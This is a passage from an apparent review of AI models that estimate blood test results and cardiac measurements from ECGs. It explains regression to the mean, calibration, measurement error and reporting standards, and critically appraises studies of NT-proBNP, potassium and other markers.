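If R² is 0.26, patients whose measured value is 10 units above the mean receive estimates averaging only 2.6 units above it. This figure is exact if the relationship between measured and estimated values is a straight line, and otherwise describes the general trend.

*CARDIAC-FM* reports a correlation of 0.51 between LVEF estimated from the ECG alone and LVEF measured by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and includes it among the correlations it describes as strong. The corresponding R² is 0.26. If a group's average LVEF were 60%, patients in that group with a true LVEF of 40% would receive an average estimate of about 55%.

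A model that underestimates high values may still rank patients well enough to be useful, as long as doctors don't apply the ordinary cut-off to its estimates. In *Monitoring serum potassium concentration in patients with severe hyperkalemia*, the network's estimates ranged from 5.5 to 7.5 mmol/L, while laboratory values reached 10.0. The researchers set the ECG threshold for severe hyperkalaemia at 5.5 mmol/L instead of 6.5.

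Estimates that are shrunk toward the mean can still be perfectly calibrated. If they are, patients with an estimate 2.6 units above the mean have true values that average 2.6 units above it. The estimates are too close to the mean, on average, only when patients are grouped by their true value, which a doctor doesn't know at the time.

Stretching the estimates back out would magnify their errors. With an R² of 0.26, it would mean multiplying every estimate's distance from the mean by 1 ÷ 0.26, or about 3.8. Patients 10 units above the mean would then receive an average estimate 10 units above it, but the standard deviation of the errors would rise from 0.86 to 1.69 times that of the true values. That is worse than guessing the average for everyone, which gives 1.00.

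Some networks are trained to minimise absolute error instead of squared error, which makes the median the best single estimate for a group. Suppose five patients have identical ECGs and NT-proBNP levels of 100, 150, 200, 400 and 1,650 pg/mL. Their mean is 500 and their median is 200. Estimating 200 for all of them gives a mean absolute error of 360, compared with 460 for an estimate of 500, so training moves the estimate towards 200. That is 300 too low on average. For markers like NT-proBNP, where a few patients have very high levels, this underestimation adds to the shrinkage.

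Liu and colleagues dealt with the high levels by training on the logarithm of the concentration, so that an estimate of twice the true value counted as the same size of error at 100 pg/mL as at 5,000. This is sensible, because a gap of 100 pg/mL matters much more at 300 than at 10,000, but it can make results hard to interpret. *Identifying heart failure dynamics using multi-point electrocardiograms and deep learning* reports a mean absolute error of 0.688 for BNP on a logarithmic scale. If that is a plain natural logarithm, a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of two. But the paper's graph uses normalised logarithms, and converting those back into concentrations also requires their standard deviation.

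### The Oldenburg results

Palanchuk's thesis reports mean absolute error, limits of agreement and Passing–Bablok regression for the NT-proBNP model described earlier, which uses twelve leads and 33 other inputs. On a test set of 910 ECGs, the mean absolute error was 514 pg/mL and the mean difference was −218 pg/mL, with limits of agreement from −1,583 to +1,147 pg/mL. These limits are about 2,700 pg/mL apart, which is wide for a dataset that excluded every value above 3,000 pg/mL.

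The Passing–Bablok line was:

Estimate = 151 + 0.58 × laboratory value

Estimate and laboratory value are equal at about 360 pg/mL. A patient at 100 would read about 210 on this line, and a patient at 2,000 would read about 1,310. To reach an estimate of 2,000, NICE's threshold for an assessment within two weeks, the true level would have to be about 3,190, which is above every value in the data. Individual estimates scatter widely around the line, so some patients will have reached 2,000. (The slope of 0.58 is not an R². Passing–Bablok regression allows for error in both measurements, which usually makes its line steeper than the one in the derivation above.)

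The errors also grew with the concentration. This violates an assumption behind the limits of agreement, so the limits are probably too wide for patients with low levels and too narrow for those with high ones. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a concentration, and Palanchuk left them out of the Passing–Bablok analysis because the software couldn't handle them.

Palanchuk trained this network on absolute error, which could explain why its estimates were too low on average, but this may not be the only reason. In an earlier experiment, which capped NT-proBNP at 10,000 pg/mL instead of removing values above 3,000, a network trained on squared error underestimated by 1,182 pg/mL on average. If it had correctly learned the group averages, its mean difference would have been near zero. Its mean absolute error was 2,318 pg/mL, so the error of 514 pg/mL depends heavily on removing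 high values. They couldn't be removed in practice, because nobody knows before the blood test which patients are above 3,000. The regression test set was over a third smaller than the test set for the yes-or-no task, which kept these patients and had 1,435 ECGs.

The appendices repeat the analysis for three other blood tests. The last two columns below apply each fitted line to an example value.

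| | Mean absolute error | Limits of agreement | Slope | True value | Estimate on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NT-proBNP (pg/mL) | 514 | −1,583 to +1,147 | 0.58 | 2,000 | 1,311 |
| Haemoglobin (g/dL) | 1.60 | −4.14 to +4.03 | 0.29 | 8 | 11.2 |
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 34.5 | −126 to +97 | 0.21 | 300 | 154 |
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 0.51 | −1.5 to +1.3 | 0.10 | 6.5 | 4.4 |

The potassium result is the most worrying. The average error was only 0.51 mmol/L, but on the fitted line a patient with a potassium of 6.5, who needs emergency treatment, would have a normal estimate of 4.4. For haemoglobin, the mean difference was only −0.05 g/dL, but the estimates for severely anaemic patients were several g/dL too high. Palanchuk warns against comparing the four tests directly, because the glucose and potassium models used only lead II and fewer other inputs. The Stockholm network estimated potassium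 much better, so the potassium line's slope of 0.10 isn't the best that can be achieved from an ECG.

The yes-or-no model for NT-proBNP of at least 300 pg/mL had an AUROC of 0.876. The thesis counts its results by 2.5-second segment, with four segments from each ECG:

| | NT-proBNP 300 or above | NT-proBNP below 300 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says high | 3,600 | 244 | 3,844 |
| Model says low | 912 | 984 | 1,896 |
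| Total | 4,512 | 1,228 | 5,740 |

Sensitivity and specificity were both 80%. Of the 1,896 segments that the model classified as low, 912 (48%) came from patients whose NT-proBNP was high. *N-terminal Pro-B-Type Natriuretic Peptide (NT-proBNP) Versus Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography*, a systematic review, confirms that the blood test itself is useful at this threshold because it can rule out acute heart failure.

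A positive result was right 94% of the time, but 78.6% of the segments came from patients with high levels, so calling every patient high would have been correct for that share of segments. The twelve-lead model was correct for 79.9%, and the version that received only lead II was correct for 77.0%. If the same sensitivity and specificity held in a clinic where only one patient in five had a high level, about 6% of negative results would be wrong.

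Palanchuk also trained a model to sort patients into the three ranges that NICE uses. It was correct for 79% of segments below 400 pg/mL and 67% of those above 2,000, but only 23% (378 of 1,640) of those in between, which is worse than choosing at random. Patients in the middle range can resemble those on either side, and the thesis suggests that their heart conditions also vary widely. NICE recommends an assessment within six weeks for patients in the middle range, so the model would often suggest the wrong urgency for them.

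Four segments of one ten-second recording are very similar, so 5,740 segments contain much less information than 5,740 patients would, and confidence intervals calculated from them are probably too narrow. A doctor would want one estimate for each ECG, and averaging the four outputs might reduce the error a little. The patients all came from one hospital. The study also doesn't compare the model with a constant guess or with a model that doesn't use the ECG.

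### A larger comparison with MRI

*Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms* (Brody, Yogeswaran and colleagues, 2026) avoids several of these problems. The team estimated the size of the left atrium, the chamber that receives blood from the lungs, from the ECG alone and compared the result with an MRI from the same day. They used data from 48,300 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and kept half of the volunteers for testing.

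| | MRI mean ± standard deviation | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest volume in a beat (mL) | 29.0 ± 12.8 | 8.6 | 11.5 | 0.50 |
| Largest volume in a beat (mL) | 72.5 ± 21.7 | 14.8 | 19.1 | 0.50 |
| Left atrial ejection fraction (%) | 61.0 ± 7.9 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 0.40 |

Guessing the average for everyone gives a root mean squared error equal to the standard deviation. Compared with that guess, the network reduced the error by about a tenth, from 12.8 to 11.5 mL for the smallest volume, from 21.7 to 19.1 mL for the largest, and from 7.9 to 7.3 points for the ejection fraction. The mean differences between estimates and measurements were below 1 mL for the volumes and below 1 point for the ejection fraction, but the estimates for people with extreme values were too close to the mean. For the smallest volume, which averages 29 mL, the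 errors imply limits of agreement of about ±23 mL.

These estimates couldn't replace an MRI scan in a hospital, but they did predict who would later develop heart failure. Each standard deviation increase in the atrium's maximum volume, adjusted for body size, was associated with a 53% higher risk when the volume was estimated from the ECG and a 36% higher risk when it was measured by MRI. With only 118 cases, the confidence intervals overlap, so the estimate isn't clearly the better predictor. But it may reflect other signs of heart disease besides the size of the atrium, so it could be useful as a risk score even though it measures volume poorly.

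### Errors in the reference measurement

Disagreement between an estimate and a reference measurement isn't always the model's fault. If the two have independent errors, their variances add up:

Variance of the differences = variance of the model's errors + variance of the reference's errors

If the differences between ECG and ultrasound LVEF have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the errors in the ultrasound readings have a standard deviation of 5 points, then the model's own errors have a standard deviation of √(64 − 25), or 6.2 points. Errors in the ultrasound readings also limit the R² a model can reach. If true LVEF varies among patients with a standard deviation of 10 points, the ultrasound readings have a variance of 100 + 25, and a model that estimated true LVEF perfectly would have an R² of 0.8.

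Ultrasound LVEF depends on the operator and varies between observers, as Dembi, Patankar and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Continuous Quantification of Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction*. Besides the differences in tracing, a second scan adds variation because the operator holds the probe at a slightly different angle, and the heart's filling and the patient's blood pressure may have changed. The limits of ±10.4 points given above for ultrasound software are a useful comparison for ECG models, because even software that works from moving images of the heart can differ from a reference reading by that much.

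Random errors of this kind do limited harm in training because they tend to cancel out over thousands of patients, but systematic differences between methods don't cancel. Ultrasound usually gives smaller ventricular volumes than MRI, partly because an ultrasound view can miss the tip of the ventricle. LVEF is a ratio, so some of this difference disappears, but the two methods can still give different values for the same patient. A network trained on ultrasound will reproduce any consistent difference from MRI, which will then appear as the network's error if its estimates are compared with MRI.

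Laboratory results vary less, at least for potassium. *Comparison of an AI-enabled single-lead ECG monitor and point-of-care testing* (Chiang, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) reports potassium measurements by a bedside analyser and a central laboratory in samples from 29 dialysis patients. The limits of agreement between the two were −0.12 to +0.47 mmol/L, compared with −0.84 to +1.75 mmol/L for the ECG estimate. Laboratory error can therefore explain only a small part of the ECG estimate's disagreement.

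A patient's true level also varies from day to day without any change in health. Laboratories combine this biological variation with their own measurement error to decide whether two results really differ:

Smallest meaningful change = 1.96 × √2 × √(measurement variation² + biological variation²)

Measurement variation and biological variation, which is change in the patient's own level, are both given as percentages of the level. If measurement variation were 5% and biological variation 20%, two results would have to differ by about 57% before a doctor could be confident of a real change. Biological variation matters most when the blood test and the ECG are far apart in time. If they happen at the same moment, the blood test measures the level the patient had during the ECG.

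Studies differ in how long a gap they allow between the ECG and the blood test. Von Bachmann and colleagues allowed 60 minutes in either direction, and the average gap for potassium was 16 minutes. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours for NT-proBNP, long enough for treatment to change the level considerably. In a thesis, Palanchuk allowed three hours for NT-proBNP but only two minutes for haemoglobin, which doctors measure more often. Widening Palanchuk's window for glucose from five minutes to an hour barely changed the mean absolute error, from 34.5 to 34.3 mg/dL, so the time gap was evidently not the main source of error for glucose.

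Researchers know a person's age exactly, so when a network estimates age from an ECG, none of the error comes from the reference. *Electrocardiogram derived heart age models agreement, accuracy and predictive ability* tests three such networks. Their correlations with true age were between 0.71 and 0.73, and their mean absolute errors were between 6.4 and 7.8 years. The networks also disagreed with each other, with limits of agreement about 9 years either side of the mean difference. Two hospitals using different networks could therefore get quite different estimates from the same recording.

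### Reporting and bias-assessment standards

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is one of several checklists that now cover studies of this kind, and it applies to prediction models. Under it, researchers should describe where their data came from, how they defined the outcome and how they handled missing values. They should also explain how they measured discrimination (the ability to rank patients), calibration and clinical usefulness, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups, so an AUROC alone is not enough.

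STARD-AI, published in 2025, is a reporting checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Like the older STARD checklist that it extends, it requires a table of test results against the reference standard, the time between the test and the reference standard, and any treatment given in that interval. Readers need the table because the AUROC and sensitivity don't show what share of the negative results were wrong, which was almost half in Palanchuk's counts.

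PROBAST+AI, also from 2025, helps reviewers judge whether a prediction study is likely to be biased and whether it applies to the patients they have in mind. Reviewers consider the participants, the model's inputs, the outcome and the analysis. One question is whether every input would be available when a doctor uses the model. Palanchuk's model doesn't meet this criterion because one of its inputs is the time between the ECG and the blood test.

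None of these three was written mainly for models that estimate a number in place of a measurement. Under GRRAS, an older set of guidelines for agreement studies from 2011, researchers should report estimates of agreement with their statistical uncertainty, and details such as the interval between measurements. An ECG study that reports a concentration or an LVEF needs to meet both kinds of standard, and should give its errors in the units that doctors use.

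## Studies of blood tests estimated from stored recordings

Most of the evidence on how well AI can estimate blood test results from an ECG comes from old hospital records, which are cheap to use and give large samples. But these records include a blood result only if someone had a reason to order the test, so the people in these studies tend to be sicker than those a screening programme would reach.

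### NT-proBNP in the general population

Two German health studies largely avoid this problem, because they invited randomly chosen residents and took blood from those who came. Neyazi, Bremer and colleagues (*Deep learning-based NT-proBNP prediction from the ECG for risk assessment*) trained a network on twelve-lead ECGs alone from people aged 45 to 74 in Hamburg, using 5,416 recordings for development and about 2,840 for testing. They then ran the finished network on two groups from the Study of Health in Pomerania, in north-eastern Germany, with 3,002 people in SHIP-START and 3,819 in SHIP-TREND. Most participants were fairly healthy. The median NT-proBNP was 81 pg/mL in Hamburg and lower in Pomerania, well below even the European outpatient cut-off of 125.

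The network estimated the logarithm of the concentration. For comparison, the team fitted two linear regressions that did not use the ECG. One used only age and sex, and the other also used body mass index, high blood pressure, diabetes, smoking, LDL cholesterol, atrial fibrillation and kidney function.

| Correlation with measured NT-proBNP | Hamburg | SHIP-START | SHIP-TREND |
|---|---|---|---|
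| ECG alone | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Age and sex | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Age, sex and seven other factors | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Based on the squared Hamburg correlations, the ECG model explains 32% of the variation in NT-proBNP, and the model using age and sex explains 23%. The gap was much wider in the earlier abstract by Neyazi and colleagues, where the ECG explained 26% and age and sex only 7%. The abstract used a different network, but the gap was probably wider mainly because it did not use a logarithmic scale. Without logarithms, a few people with very high levels account for most of the variation, and age does not predict well who they are. On a logarithmic scale, ordinary differences between healthy people make up more of the variation, and NT-proBNP rises fairly steadily with age.

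These figures also give a minimum for what the ECG adds to age and sex. A regression using all three would do at least as well as the ECG alone, so the ECG adds at least 9 percentage points in Hamburg (to the 23% from age and sex), 5 in SHIP-START and 10 in SHIP-TREND. The true gain could be larger, and could be measured by fitting a combined model.

Against the fuller clinical model, which is a harder test, the ECG network did slightly better in Hamburg and about equally well in Pomerania. The Pomeranian comparison favours the clinical models, because the team fitted them to each group separately but used the Hamburg network unchanged. The network's practical advantage is that it does about as well without a blood sample. The fuller clinical model needs one for cholesterol and kidney function, and the laboratory could then measure NT-proBNP as well.

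The team then asked how well each marker identified people who already had heart failure.

| AUROC for existing heart failure | Hamburg | SHIP-START | SHIP-TREND |
|---|---|---|---|
| NT-proBNP estimated from the ECG | 0.795 | 0.816 | 0.783 |
| Measured NT-proBNP | 0.838 | 0.835 | 0.821 |
| Clinical factors only | 0.823 | 0.844 | 0.869 |
| Clinical factors and ECG estimate | 0.843 | 0.866 | 0.873 |
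| Clinical factors and measured NT-proBNP | 0.851 | 0.865 | 0.883 |

The ECG estimate's AUROC came within 0.02 to 0.04 of the blood test's, but a list of ordinary clinical facts (third row) did about as well as the blood test, or better. Adding the ECG estimate to those facts raised the AUROC by 0.004 to 0.022, and adding the measured NT-proBNP level raised it by 0.014 to 0.028. Neither addition significantly moved people between risk categories. So the ECG estimate nearly matches NT-proBNP partly because NT-proBNP itself contributes little in a mostly healthy population.

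The small differences in the table are also less certain than they look. Only 64 people in the Hamburg test had heart failure, but the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.793 to 0.796 for the ECG estimate. The usual formula gives roughly 0.73 to 0.86 for that many cases. The published interval seems to reflect the precision of the average across 1,000 resampled runs, rather than how much the result would vary with different patients. The paper's significance tests rely on the same narrow intervals, so they can't show which of two similar models is better.

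The ECG estimate predicted later heart failure about as well as the blood test, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.71 over four follow-up periods, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for the blood test. But the blood test was better at predicting atrial fibrillation and death from cardiovascular disease at every follow-up. In SHIP-TREND, after a median of seven years, the blood test's AUROC for cardiovascular death was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the ECG estimate.

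### How an imprecise estimate can predict disease

An estimate can miss most of the variation in a blood marker and still detect heart failure nearly as well as the marker does, because the marker is also an imperfect indicator of the heart's condition.

Suppose that the blood level and the ECG estimate both depend on the strain on the heart, and that each also depends on something else. For the blood level this includes kidney function and body weight. For the ECG estimate it includes the position of the heart in the chest and harmless quirks of conduction. If these other influences are unrelated to each other and to the strain, then:

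Correlation (estimate, blood level) = correlation (estimate, strain) × correlation (blood level, strain)

If the blood level and the ECG estimate each correlate with heart strain at 0.8, and nothing else links them, they correlate with each other at only 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), which is the figure in SHIP-START. The estimate would then be a poor guide to the blood concentration but as useful as the blood test for identifying people with strained hearts. This formula is only an idealisation, because other influences overlap. For example, both the blood level and the ECG change with age.

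Training a network on NT-proBNP can work better for detecting heart failure than training it on the diagnosis itself. In the earlier abstract by Neyazi and colleagues, a network trained to recognise heart failure directly reached an AUROC of 0.75, while the one trained on NT-proBNP reached 0.82. Only about 4% of the Hamburg participants had heart failure, so the network trained on the diagnosis had at most a few hundred positive examples. Every participant had an NT-proBNP level, which also reflects differences between hearts that doctors would not yet diagnose as failing.

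Direct training does well when there are enough cases. *N-terminal Pro-B-Type Natriuretic Peptide (NT-proBNP) Versus Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography*, a review of emergency department studies, found four comparisons in which researchers applied both the blood test and an ECG model to the same patients. The ECG model had the higher AUROC in all four, at 0.89 to 0.92 against 0.75 to 0.80 for NT-proBNP. But the target was a low LVEF (35% or below in some studies, 40% or below in others), which such models are trained to detect, whereas NT-proBNP also rises in heart failure with a normal LVEF. None of the studies compared the two tests for acute heart failure as diagnosed by a panel of experts, which is the comparison that matters for a breathless patient.

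### NT-proBNP in hospital patients

Liu and colleagues studied hospital patients in Taipei and trained networks to estimate both NT-proBNP and its active counterpart, BNP, from twelve-lead ECGs alone. The development set had 47,709 ECGs, each paired with one of the two blood tests taken within 24 hours. They used the same cut-offs, 500 and 1,000 pg/mL, for both markers.

For NT-proBNP, the AUROC was about 0.86 at both cut-offs in 911 patients from the training hospital and 0.88 in 2,076 patients from a second hospital. For BNP, it was 0.88 to 0.89 in 3,090 patients at the training hospital and 0.85 to 0.86 in 3,966 at the second. Across these tests, sensitivity ranged from 68% to 85% and specificity from 78% to 86%.

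Using the same cut-offs for NT-proBNP and BNP makes results for the two markers hard to compare, because NT-proBNP levels are usually several times higher. In the training hospital's test set, 27% of the patients tested for NT-proBNP were at or above 1,000 pg/mL, compared with 10% of those tested for BNP. Both cut-offs are also higher than the 300 and 400 pg/mL that doctors use to rule out heart failure. A network that misses 15% to 32% of patients above 500 pg/mL is unlikely to be safe for ruling out heart failure at 300 pg/mL.

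The BNP and NT-proBNP estimates had a correlation of 0.93, although no record in the study contained both blood tests. The networks appear to have learned one signal of heart strain and used it to estimate both markers. Standard ECG measurements and diagnoses, such as the QT interval, the direction of the T wave and atrial fibrillation, accounted for about 52% of the variation in the NT-proBNP estimates and 55% to 60% in the BNP estimates. Higher estimates were also associated with a higher risk of death. At the first hospital, 27% of patients in the top quarter of estimated BNP had died by eight years, compared with 12% in the bottom quarter. After adjustment for age and sex, the risk in the top quarter was still 2.8 times as high.

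*CardioCLIP* (Shibata, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) combined the ECG with a chest X-ray, another quick test that many of these patients have anyway. It used 24,135 same-day pairs from 9,458 cardiology patients in Kobe, Japan. The researchers first trained two networks, one for each test, to produce similar outputs for the ECG and X-ray of the same patient. A small third network then took these outputs one at a time, so it could make a prediction from the ECG and update it when the X-ray arrived.

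In Kobe, the AUROC for detecting a BNP above 100 pg/mL was 0.89 with the ECG alone, 0.85 with the X-ray alone and 0.90 with both, so the X-ray added almost nothing. It helped more when the team tested the system on 40,285 patients from a Boston hospital. The AUROC for detecting abnormal NT-proBNP, for which the paper's main text gives no cut-off, was 0.84 with the ECG alone, 0.85 with the X-ray alone and 0.89 with both. One possible reason is that the ECG network had learned details of the Kobe recordings that did not apply to the Boston ones, which left more for the X-ray to contribute.

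### Potassium

The first large model for high potassium came from the Mayo Clinic in 2019. According to Shaulian and colleagues, its developers had about 449,000 patients' recordings to train it on, over 1.5 million in all, and gave it only leads I and II. At a potassium cut-off of 5.5 mmol/L, its AUROC was between 0.853 and 0.883 at the validation sites. It gave a score for whether potassium was high but did not estimate the concentration.

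Lin, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Point-of-care artificial intelligence-enabled ECG for dyskalemia*, estimated blood potassium concentration with a neural network that analysed twelve-lead ECGs. They tested it on records from 34,803 emergency visits to a medical centre in Taiwan and 6,492 visits to a community hospital, all with a laboratory potassium result within an hour of the ECG. The mean absolute error was 0.365 mmol/L at the medical centre and 0.364 mmol/L at the community hospital. The ECG estimate would have been ready about 43 minutes before the laboratory result at the medical centre and 34 minutes before it at the community hospital.

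An error of 0.365 mmol/L is about a fifth of the width of the normal range, which runs from 3.5 to 5.3 mmol/L. If errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, their standard deviation is the mean absolute error divided by 0.80, so about 95% of them lie within 2.46 times the mean absolute error. The table applies this to an estimate of 4.4 mmol/L, the middle of the normal range. The first and third errors are the ends of the range of errors in the systematic review by Kaur and colleagues, and the last comes from an intensive care study described below.

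| Mean absolute error (mmol/L) | About 95% of errors within | True level when the estimate is 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | ±0.64 | 3.8 to 5.0 |
| 0.365 | ±0.90 | 3.5 to 5.3 |
| 0.53 | ±1.30 | 3.1 to 5.7 |
| 0.684 | ±1.68 | 2.7 to 6.1 |

With the error that Lin and colleagues found, when an estimate is in the exact middle of the normal range, the true value could be anywhere in that range. With an error of 0.53, the true potassium could also be too low or too high. Real errors tend to be larger for patients with extreme values, so the table probably makes estimates for those patients look more accurate than they are.

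The network detected dangerous potassium levels better than it measured ordinary ones. For potassium of 6.5 mmol/L or above, the AUROC was 0.97 at the medical centre and 0.99 at the community hospital. For 2.5 mmol/L or below, it was 0.95 and 0.92, respectively. Mild low potassium, at 3.5 mmol/L or below, was the hardest to detect, as expected from the smaller electrical changes it causes.

High potassium (5.5 or above) was rare, found at 2.1% of visits to the medical centre and 1.4% of those to the community hospital, so only 10% to 15% of the network's alarms for it were correct. A negative result lowered the chance of high potassium from about 2% to between 0.2% and 0.3%. Low potassium (3.5 or below) was common, found at about one visit in five, and a negative result ruled it out less reliably. Roughly 9% of patients with a negative result had low potassium.

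Patients with false alarms, meaning a normal laboratory potassium but an estimate of 3.5 or below, were older than patients with two normal results, and more of them had diabetes, kidney disease and heart failure. Their risk of death within 30 days was 40% higher. The patients whose low potassium the network missed were younger and healthier than those with two normal results. An estimate of low potassium therefore partly indicates that the patient is ill. Lin and colleagues present this as a benefit because the estimate can identify people at risk, but a doctor who gave potassium in response to a false alarm would be treating a problem the patient does not have.

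A bedside blood gas analyser is the obvious alternative to estimating potassium from an electrocardiogram. *Point-of-Care Potassium Measurement vs Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Hyperkalemia Detection* (2025) compares the two methods in 267 intensive care patients, 15 of whom had a laboratory potassium of 5.5 or above.

| | Bedside blood test | ECG estimate |
|---|---|---|
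| Mean absolute error (mmol/L) | 0.211 | 0.684 |
| AUROC | 0.933 | 0.884 |
| High potassium detected | 11 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| False alarms | 4 of 252 | 92 of 252 |

The ECG estimate and the bedside test result were both available about 35 minutes before the central laboratory's result. The study suggests using the ECG first and confirming with the bedside test. This makes sense if the ECG's higher sensitivity is real, but with 15 cases, the difference is only three patients. The ECG estimate's average error was more than three times the bedside test's, so the bedside test is the better choice for measuring the value when a blood gas analyser is available.

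Outside hospital there is no such analyser, and a watch or handheld recorder usually captures only one lead. *Artificial intelligence-enabled single-lead ECG for non-invasive hyperkalemia detection* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to detect high potassium from lead I alone, with a cut-off of 5.5 mmol/L. Its AUROC was 0.936 on test patients from the development period at a Beijing hospital, 0.858 on later patients at the same hospital and 0.808 at a hospital in Tianjin. For potassium levels of 6.0 mmol/L or above, the AUROC was 0.940 on the later Beijing patients and 0.861 in Tianjin.

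The negative predictive value in Tianjin was above 99.3%, mostly because few people there had high potassium. The team used lead I from ordinary hospital ECGs, which a technician recorded while the patient lay still. The team also built a handheld prototype but reports only a few example readings from it, so the accuracy at home is still unknown. As in Taiwan, false alarms were more common among sicker people. In Tianjin, 4.4% of the people with a false alarm had heart failure, compared with 1.3% of those the network correctly cleared.

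### The potassium studies taken together

Kaur and colleagues searched for every peer-reviewed study from 2016 to 2026 that compared an AI estimate from the ECG with a laboratory potassium result in adults, and found 33. Of these, 28 tried to detect high potassium, 14 tried to detect low potassium, and 10 estimated the concentration (some did more than one).

Studies of high potassium often reported AUROCs between the high 0.8s and the mid-0.9s, while AUROCs for low potassium were frequently below 0.8. Mean absolute errors ranged from about 0.26 to 0.53 mmol/L in the studies the reviewers selected for this comparison. The intensive care study, also one of the 33, had a larger error of 0.684 mmol/L, so 0.53 is not an upper limit.

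An error inside this range is not by itself evidence of skill either. In the Stockholm study by von Bachmann and colleagues, methods that did barely better than guessing the average had errors of about 0.34 mmol/L.

The reviewers rated the risk of bias as low in four studies, high in six and unclear in 23. The risk was unclear mostly because the papers left out details such as the time between the ECG and the blood sample, or whether the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets. One study carries a notice from its journal expressing concern about the availability of its data.

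Two of the recurring faults make a model look better than it is. Some teams included only patients with clearly high or clearly normal potassium, leaving out the borderline patients who are hardest to classify. Others artificially balanced their data so that high and normal values were equally common. Several small studies of this kind reported 96% to 98% accuracy. Larger studies with a realistic mix of patients reported AUROCs of about 0.85 to 0.92, which are more believable. The reviewers did not combine the results into a single estimate because the studies differed so much in cut-off, patients and type of recording.

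Even the more modest results are better than those of doctors reading the ECG unaided, the comparison in which AI has its largest advantage. In one study in the review, a smartphone program that analysed ECGs had an AUROC of about 0.90 for high potassium, compared with 0.66 for the consensus of emergency physicians, who detected only about 20% of cases.

Positive predictive values were low throughout. In one emergency department, only 3% of alarms were correct overall, and about 15% were correct among patients with severely reduced kidney function. Kaur and colleagues conclude that the method could help to rule out high potassium or prioritise blood tests, but cannot replace laboratory testing. The evidence supports this, although ruling out high potassium is not difficult when 98% of patients don't have it.

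### Other electrolytes, creatinine and stated uncertainty

The Stockholm study is the best available comparison of how well AI estimates each blood test, because von Bachmann and colleagues used the same network design and data from the same emergency departments for all of them. The potassium data alone covered 165,508 patients and 290,889 ECGs. The researchers did not give the network patients' age, sex or vital signs.

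| | Correlation with laboratory value | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium | 0.58 | 0.285 mmol/L |
| Creatinine | 0.35 | 26.7 µmol/L |
| Calcium | 0.27 | 0.088 mmol/L |
| Sodium | 0.22 | 2.5 mmol/L |

The team judges the last three unlikely to have much practical use. For both sodium and calcium, the network mostly predicted the average. Calcium affects the heart's electrical activity, mainly by changing the QT interval. But the body controls calcium so tightly that 95% of patients were within 0.26 mmol/L of the mean, and such small differences may not be visible on an electrocardiogram.

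A network may be able to recognise extreme concentrations even if it can't estimate ordinary ones accurately, so yes-or-no classification can make its estimates seem better than they are. When the team trained networks to detect calcium below 2.0 mmol/L, the AUROC was 0.78, although the estimates of calcium concentration were nearly worthless. For calcium above 2.75 mmol/L, the AUROC was 0.66. For potassium, it was 0.81 below 3.5 mmol/L and 0.89 above 5.5 mmol/L. When the team divided the concentrations into more and narrower bands, performance fell, and it fell faster for calcium than for potassium.

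Creatinine correlates with the ECG somewhat better than sodium or calcium does, perhaps because long-standing kidney disease also changes the heart. The highest creatinine values, which occur in patients whose kidneys are failing, were the hardest to estimate. In *Regressing Creatinine from Single-Lead Electrocardiograms*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, Stritzel (2026) assesses self-supervised networks on the harder problem of estimating creatinine from only one lead. These networks first learn the structure of ECGs from recordings without blood results. This approach is appealing when recordings are plentiful and matching blood tests are scarce, but it can't supply information that the ECG lacks.

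The Stockholm team also tried to make the potassium network state how uncertain it was. Each network gave two outputs for a recording, an estimate and an expected variance, and training minimised this loss:

Loss = (true value − estimate)² ÷ (2 × expected variance) + ½ × log (expected variance)

The first term is large when the network predicts a small variance but makes a large error. The second term penalises large variances, which keeps the network from predicting high uncertainty for every case. Together they push the predicted variance towards the typical squared error for similar recordings. This variance captures uncertainty that more training would not remove, such as when two patients have identical ECGs but different potassium levels.

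A second kind of uncertainty arises when a recording is unlike anything in the training data. To measure it, the team trained five networks from different random starting points and checked how much their estimates differed. The estimates should differ more when the networks are extrapolating than when the training data included many similar recordings.

Both measures partly tracked the size of the errors. They rose towards very high and very low potassium, where the errors were larger, and when the team added electrical noise to the recordings. With noise as strong as the signal, the mean absolute error rose from 0.30 to 0.37 mmol/L, slightly worse than guessing the average, and the expected standard deviation rose from 0.39 to 0.48. A warning based on these measures could catch some noisy recordings.

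It would probably miss a loose electrode, though, since that resembles the partly blanked recordings that the networks failed to flag.

### Whole panels of blood tests

Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff investigated which blood test results are reflected in the ECG. They used 385,480 samples from 127,994 patients at the Boston hospital and trained a single network to estimate all the tests together. The network's inputs were the twelve-lead ECG; the patient's age, sex, race, height, weight, body mass index, temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure; and a marker for each missing value. The blood result had to fall within 60 minutes of the ECG.

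The team tested 137 abnormalities, counting high and low values of the same substance separately. It set the standard that the lower end of the 95% interval for the AUROC had to exceed 0.70, and 24 abnormalities met it. These are some of them:

| Abnormality | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| NT-proBNP ≥ 353 pg/mL | 0.903 | 0.883 to 0.923 |
| Haemoglobin ≥ 17.5 g/dL | 0.870 | 0.816 to 0.919 |
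| Paracetamol ≥ 30 µg/mL | 0.846 | 0.750 to 0.931 |
| Creatinine ≥ 1.2 mg/dL | 0.788 | 0.780 to 0.797 |
| Haemoglobin ≤ 13.7 g/dL | 0.771 | 0.761 to 0.780 |
| Albumin ≤ 3.5 g/dL | 0.771 | 0.751 to 0.790 |

The other 113 abnormalities did not reach that level, and neither high nor low potassium is among the 24. This is surprising, because potassium has the most direct effect on the ECG of any common blood test. The network's design may be partly responsible, since it estimated every test at once and processed the recording in 2.5-second pieces. The study's ranking of blood tests does not follow the strength of their known effects on the heart's electrical activity.

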